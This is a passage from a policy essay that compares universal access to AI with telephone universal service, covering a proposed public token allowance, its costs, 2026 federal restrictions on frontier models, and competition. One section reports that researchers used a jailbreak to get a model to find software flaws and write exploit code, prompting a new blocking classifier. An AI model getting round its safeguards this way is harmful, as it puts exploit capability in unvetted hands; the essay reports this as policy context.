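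In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026), former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler names the gap in access to AI the "token divide" and warns that falling prices alone will not close it.

The closest AI proposal to a universal service program is the token floor, a publicly funded monthly allowance of AI use for every American. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, set it out in August 2026 in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*. Under his plan, Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases of tokens from certified AI providers. Each person could spend the allowance with any of them, on legal help, translation, business planning or anything else. Frazier suggests paying for it with either a charge on the revenue of frontier AI companies above some threshold or money moved from the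 Universal Service Fund.

Certification would work somewhat like eligible carrier status, and the allowance somewhat like Lifeline, except that people of all incomes would get it. The plan includes affordable reach but not nondiscrimination among businesses. Its duty to serve is limited, because certified providers would have to accept the public allowance but no company would have to seek certification. Frazier would let people choose their provider because he thinks Altman's proposal, universal basic compute, would give one private company too much control. He also rejects Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's idea of spreading the benefits of advanced AI through a "dynamic auction system", because an auction would not guarantee anyone anything.

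Frazier does not say how large the allowance should be or how capable the models must be. The second omission matters more, because a thousand tokens from a weak model are not equivalent to a thousand from a frontier model. If Congress set the allowance in tokens, providers would have reason to supply their cheapest models. If it set the allowance in dollars, people could choose between limited use of a frontier model and greater use of a simpler one.

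### What a minimum would cost

As a rough illustration, buying a chatbot subscription at the common price of $20 a month for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $65 billion a year (270 million × $20 × 12). A subsidy of $9.25 a month, Lifeline's usual amount, would cost about $30 billion a year. The levy rate on AI companies, like the contribution factor, would be calculated by dividing the program's cost by the revenue subject to the levy.

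Ramzanali and Rajan put business spending on access to foundation models at $37 billion in 2025. That figure excludes consumer subscriptions and is already old for such a fast-growing industry, so the last column of the table shows the levy on a base four times as large. The low-income rows assume that one in five adults, or 54 million people, qualify.

| Who gets the allowance | Monthly value | Annual cost | Levy on $37 billion | Levy on $148 billion |
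|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | $20 | $65 billion | 175% | 44% |
| All adults | $9.25 | $30 billion | 81% | 20% |
| Low-income adults | $20 | $13 billion | 35% | 9% |
| Low-income adults | $9.25 | $6 billion | 16% | 4% |

On the 2025 base, the $20 allowance for everyone would cost more than the whole market was worth. Even on the larger base, the levy would be close to the telephone carriers' record 48.3 percent. A low-income program looks affordable by comparison and would spend less on people who already pay for AI.

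These figures probably overstate the burden. The Treasury might get a bulk discount, many people would not use their full allowance, and much of the levy would return to AI companies as payment for tokens. But a company with mostly business customers would get back less than it paid, while one with a popular chatbot might get back more.

Frazier's other source of money, the Universal Service Fund, is far too small for a universal program. Its entire support in 2025, $8.45 billion, would cover about 13 percent of the $65 billion version. The fund could cover the cheapest low-income version, but that would take about 70 percent of the money that goes to its existing programs.

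### Who uses AI, and whether free access is enough

Ramzanali and Rajan write that nearly all Americans have used a chatbot, read an AI-written summary above their search results, watched AI-generated video or used an AI assistant at work. The inequality is more in how much people use AI and what they use it for. Frazier cites a Washington Post report that people in affluent areas use AI more, and a Microsoft estimate that 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and consume many tokens. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) contrasts heavy users of the most advanced systems, who build software and start companies with them, with the average person, for whom AI is more like a smarter search bar.

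*Agentic Inequality* (Hammond 2025) sorts these differences by whether people can get AI agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many they can run. Free chatbots largely solve the first problem. The main objection to a token floor is that anyone with a phone can already use AI for free, and developers can download open-weight models, which are published for others to run. Ramzanali and Rajan note some evidence that these models have narrowed the gap with closed ones.

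Falling prices also weaken the case for a subsidy. Frazier wrote in August that providers were charging more for tokens, but in October *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices had fallen sharply in recent months. If prices kept falling, a fixed dollar allowance would buy more AI each month, but more people could also afford AI without the allowance.

Frazier replies that free service runs out too soon to be useful. He imagines Maria, a taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas, whose free chatbot stops after five exchanges. Her landlord has used AI to draft an eviction notice, and her insurer has used it to deny a claim. A few free answers may not help her much if the other side can run a capable model for hours. Frazier cites a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time,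 so the help she is missing could be valuable. Open-weight models are free to download, but Maria would still need a powerful computer or a hosting service to run a good one.

The reply is convincing about quantity, but Maria is hypothetical, and the evidence on unequal use doesn't show that price is the obstacle. Some people may not know what AI could do for them, or may not trust it. The British writer James O'Malley is a real example of someone who runs out. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), he describes wanting AI tokens for Christmas because he keeps using up his supply. But he calls himself middle-class and already relies on ChatGPT for research and programming. A universal allowance would immediately help heavy users like him but do little for someone who has never reached the limit of a free account.

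In *Access to Generative AI* (2026), Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Chen suggest that access to a technology becomes a right rather than a privilege when people without it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. By that standard, how often people use AI matters less than what happens to those who use only free versions, such as whether tenants lose cases they would have won, or small firms lose customers, because they ran out of tokens. A trial that gave paid access to some low-income households and not to others could measure this. At $20 a month, a year's access for 10,000 people would cost $2.4 million.

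## How frontier AI differs from telephone service, and the access limits of 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But proposals for guaranteed access assume that AI companies are allowed to sell their best models to anyone who can pay.

### The restrictions and what remains of them

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. The department used export controls, which can treat giving restricted technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.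 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The government did not disclose a specific threat, so outsiders knew only Anthropic's side of the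 argument in detail.

On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, which it limited at first to about 20 approved customers at the government's request. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The government lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, 13 days after introducing it. The restriction on Mythos remained. When Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September, it again sold Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted partners (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

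In mid-July CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that a new White House program called Gold Eagle would decide which partners could use new models early. A White House official denied this and told reporters that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026). The denial seems inconsistent with Sol's release, because OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before making Sol available to the public.

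The review in force in December 2026 rests on an executive order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days precede release to these partners, though news reports often describe them as preceding public release. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

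The White House completed the detailed framework in early August and showed it to selected companies, but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The framework covers only closed models, not open-weight ones, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. The order does not penalize a company for staying out, but since June every developer has known that the government can take a product off the market within hours.

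Congress has not yet passed a law on the release of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators wanted more, including a power to block unsafe models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from early December, compares three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These bills would give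 the gatekeeping a legal basis, but their powers are for withholding models, whereas the telephone duties required companies to provide a service.

### Dangerous uses

A telephone company could safely connect almost anyone, because one caller could do only limited harm with a line. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A duty to sell such a model to everyone who asked would conflict with gated release, in which a new model is available only to approved users. Mallory McMorrow's campaign, in the same Michigan Senate race as El-Sayed's, objected that treating AI as a utility would complicate regulation, and this conflict is one way it could.

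The best reply is to guarantee access only to ordinary models and to vet customers who want the dangerous ones. Anthropic's two products already divide the market roughly this way, and OpenAI's "right to AI" has a similar limit. The June shutdown also supports this approach, because a person with a guaranteed allowance could have kept using Anthropic's older models, or another company's, throughout the 19 days.

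It is still hard to separate ordinary models from dangerous ones. The government had Fable 5 withdrawn even though it was the version with safeguards. Those safeguards also make the service worse for some legitimate users. Fable screens requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. The classifier it added to stop Amazon's technique works in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming more often. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. A duty to serve therefore could not guarantee an answer to every question, even though it could guarantee each person an account.

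Telephone law also had exceptions. A 1961 federal statute requires a carrier to cut off a line if a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that gamblers are using the line for betting information. But the carrier must first give the subscriber reasonable notice, and the subscriber can go to court. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June, and Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

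Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asks for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes specific limits. The government would publish its criteria, make a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the Fable shutdown, which lasted less than 30 days, but published criteria and a right of appeal might have.

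Secret gatekeeping also allows a kind of favoritism that the telephone duties do not address. In a hypothetical from the Center for American Progress, which opposes the Trump administration, an administration gives one party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other's. A neutrality rule like the one Ramzanali and Rajan drafted would not prevent this, because it binds only the provider and lets the provider obey other laws. A remedy would also have to bind the government.

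Gated release does not have to exclude users who are costly to serve. The June order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Rural hospitals already receive help from the Universal Service Fund, but the order provides no subsidy for their AI use.

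### Carrying messages and producing content

A telephone network carries what its users say to each other, whereas an AI model produces new content in response to its users. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, a 2024 essay by David Lawrence, lists this among the main differences between the two industries and calls telephone networks "merely passive pipes". Lawrence was then policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

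People don't assume that a telephone company endorses its customers' conversations, so a duty to carry them barely affects the company's own speech. An AI company, by contrast, trains its model to answer some questions and refuse others. It could argue that the First Amendment protects those choices, and that a law forcing it to answer everyone would make it produce speech it rejects.

The objection is weaker against a rule about how a provider treats its customers than against a rule about what its model says. A law could require OpenAI to sell to two similar law firms at the same price while leaving it free to set the content rules that apply to both. Enforcing this distinction would be harder, because a provider could hurt a competitor by adopting a content rule that mainly affected the competitor's product, and a court would have to decide whether the rule was a pretext.

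Government control over releases also raises a speech problem. If officials can hold back a model without publishing their reasons, they could privately ask for changes to its political answers in return for approval. The Center for American Progress raises this possibility and cites the administration's executive order against "woke AI", but gives no example of officials demanding such changes as a condition of release.

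The law would also probably classify a chatbot differently from telephone service. A chatbot generates and transforms information, which is close to the statutory definition of an information service, so the common-carrier duties in the Communications Act of 1934 almost certainly do not cover it. The FCC could not simply add chatbots to the services it guarantees to households, because section 254 of the act defines universal service as a level of telecommunications services. Congress could avoid both problems by writing a new statute for AI.

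### The cost of each request

Most of the cost of telephone service came from building and maintaining lines. An extra local call on an existing line cost very little, so a company could offer unlimited local calling for a flat monthly price. An AI provider also spends heavily before it has any customers, but each answer uses time on expensive chips that could have served someone else.

In 2026 those chips were scarce enough to limit access. For the first week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers use no more than half of their weekly limits on it, and then charged for it separately. OpenAI planned a very fast version of Sol for July but at first offered it only to select customers while it expanded capacity. Earlier in the year the White House objected, partly over computing capacity, to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies an earlier version of Mythos, according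 to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

Lawrence suggests that, once a company has trained a model, the cost of serving an additional user could be relatively low. The prices in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) show that this depends on what the user does. Sol cost $30 per million tokens of output at launch, and Luna, the cheapest model in the series, cost $6. Leaving aside the smaller charge for input, Lifeline's usual monthly discount of $9.25 would have bought

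- $9.25 ÷ $30 = about 308,000 tokens from Sol, or some 600 answers of 500 tokens each;
- $9.25 ÷ $6 = about 1.5 million tokens from Luna, or some 3,000 such answers.

Twenty short answers a day from the flagship model would therefore have cost no more than a telephone discount. An agent that produced 10 million tokens in a month on a software project would have cost $300. Unlimited local calls were affordable partly because a person can talk for only so many hours a day, but one person can run many agents at once.

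A guarantee of AI access must therefore specify a quantity. This is inconvenient but workable, since Frazier's token floor is already a fixed monthly allowance and Lifeline is a fixed amount of money. It is harder to decide whether the quantity should cover a few hundred short answers or agents that work on a task for days.

### Monopoly and competition

AI companies lack the protected monopoly that let Bell fund its cross-subsidies. If one raised business prices to pay for free household accounts, its business customers could switch to a competitor, as long-distance callers switched to MCI.

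Whether competition in AI will last is less certain. Narechania argues that machine learning tends toward natural monopoly, partly because of its costs. Training a model takes a huge investment, which a second company must duplicate and the leader can spread over more customers. The leader may also learn from their use and improve faster.

Lawrence accepts that AI has high fixed costs and that models may improve with use, but doubts that these lead to monopoly. Wireless networks also cost billions of dollars to build, and AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile still compete in the United States. The comparison is encouraging but limited. Three large carriers are not many, and a wireless company does not have to rebuild its whole network every few months to keep its customers.

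Market shares so far support him, since in 2025 the market had few sellers but no monopolist. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on model APIs that year, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. These three alone give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 federal merger guidelines.

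AI may become a *serial monopoly*, in which one company dominates until a better product displaces it. Menlo's figures give this some support, since they had put OpenAI's share at about half in 2023. By July 2026 a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had a model that beat both Fable 5 and Sol on at least one independent benchmark, according to Quartz. A temporary leader could still mistreat the developers who depend on it, so there would still be a case for nondiscrimination. But serial monopoly would not support a return to Bell's cross-subsidies, because no company would expect to lead long enough to finance decades of unprofitable service.

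Companies that compete can still be held to the duties imposed on telephone companies. Innkeepers had a duty to serve despite having competitors, as did the Kinloch company in Missouri, which competed with Bell for customers in St. Louis. But under competition, widespread affordable access can't be funded through one company's prices. The money would have to come from taxes or from a charge on all providers, which is how it has been raised for telephones since 1996.

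Lawrence's history also offers evidence for fair terms between model companies and the developers who build on their models. Bell once barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. The FCC struck down that restriction in its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, and the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Fax machines, answering machines and computer modems followed. The local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer in 1982, but 58 percent in 1986, after the breakup. Competition grew among the products people connected to the network even though the network itself stayed concentrated for much of this period. Lawrence suggests that standard interfaces could do the same for AI applications.

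Government review, however, could reduce competition. In September, more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish its review framework, arguing that secrecy favors the largest companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had shown the framework to a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Developers who don't know what the review tests cannot prepare for it. If review became both secret and unavoidable, the government might help create the kind of concentrated industry that Bell's bargain with regulators protected.

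### What one user adds for others

Each new household made the telephone network more useful to everyone already on it, so existing subscribers had a selfish reason to help pay for newcomers. A new AI user benefits other users much less, because a chatbot can give one person good answers even if nobody else uses it.

Lawrence describes a weaker counterpart, which he calls a data network effect, in which a model may improve as its developer learns from how people use it. But the benefit depends on what data the developer collects and whether it trains on that data, and mainly reaches that company's customers. In the short run, more users may make the service worse because they compete for the same chips.

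He also points out that both people on a telephone call usually want the conversation, so both benefit, while the writers whose work helped train a model may get nothing when it answers a question. A telephone network grows more valuable as people join, but more AI use could weaken the incentive to produce the writing that later models depend on.

Cybersecurity is an exception. If a rural hospital uses a capable model to find a flaw in widely used software and reports it, everyone who runs that software can install the fix. That shared benefit would justify asking even taxpayers who never use the model to subsidize defensive work. For most private uses, such as planning a business or disputing an insurance claim, the case for a subsidy has to rest on need and fairness, because these uses lack the telephone's network effect.

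### A moving frontier

A household with a telephone line in 1950 could use it for decades. Lawrence contrasts network upgrades, which came once or twice a decade, with OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years. The pace has since quickened. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced it with a better version in September.

Section 254's take-up test, which favors services that most households already buy, fits frontier AI badly. Developers would probably replace a given model several times before most households paid for it, so a similar rule would tend to guarantee access to outdated models.

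A model one generation behind the frontier would be enough for many purposes and much cheaper. OpenAI priced Terra, the middle model in the GPT-5.6 series, at half the price of GPT-5.5 and described its performance as competitive. Guaranteeing access to the older generation could thus cost about half as much while still giving people what had been a leading model a few months earlier. The delay would also give the government and outside researchers time to find dangerous flaws before a public program spread the model to everyone.

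Congress could keep the gap from widening by borrowing section 254's principle that rural service should be reasonably comparable to urban service, and requiring the guaranteed model to be reasonably comparable to the best one on general sale. Someone would have to test the models and update the standard every few months, and the FCC has never worked at that speed. The rule would also leave people with the guaranteed model at a disadvantage when they compete directly with others. A model one generation old may explain a contract well, but a person using it may still lose a negotiation to someone with a newer model.
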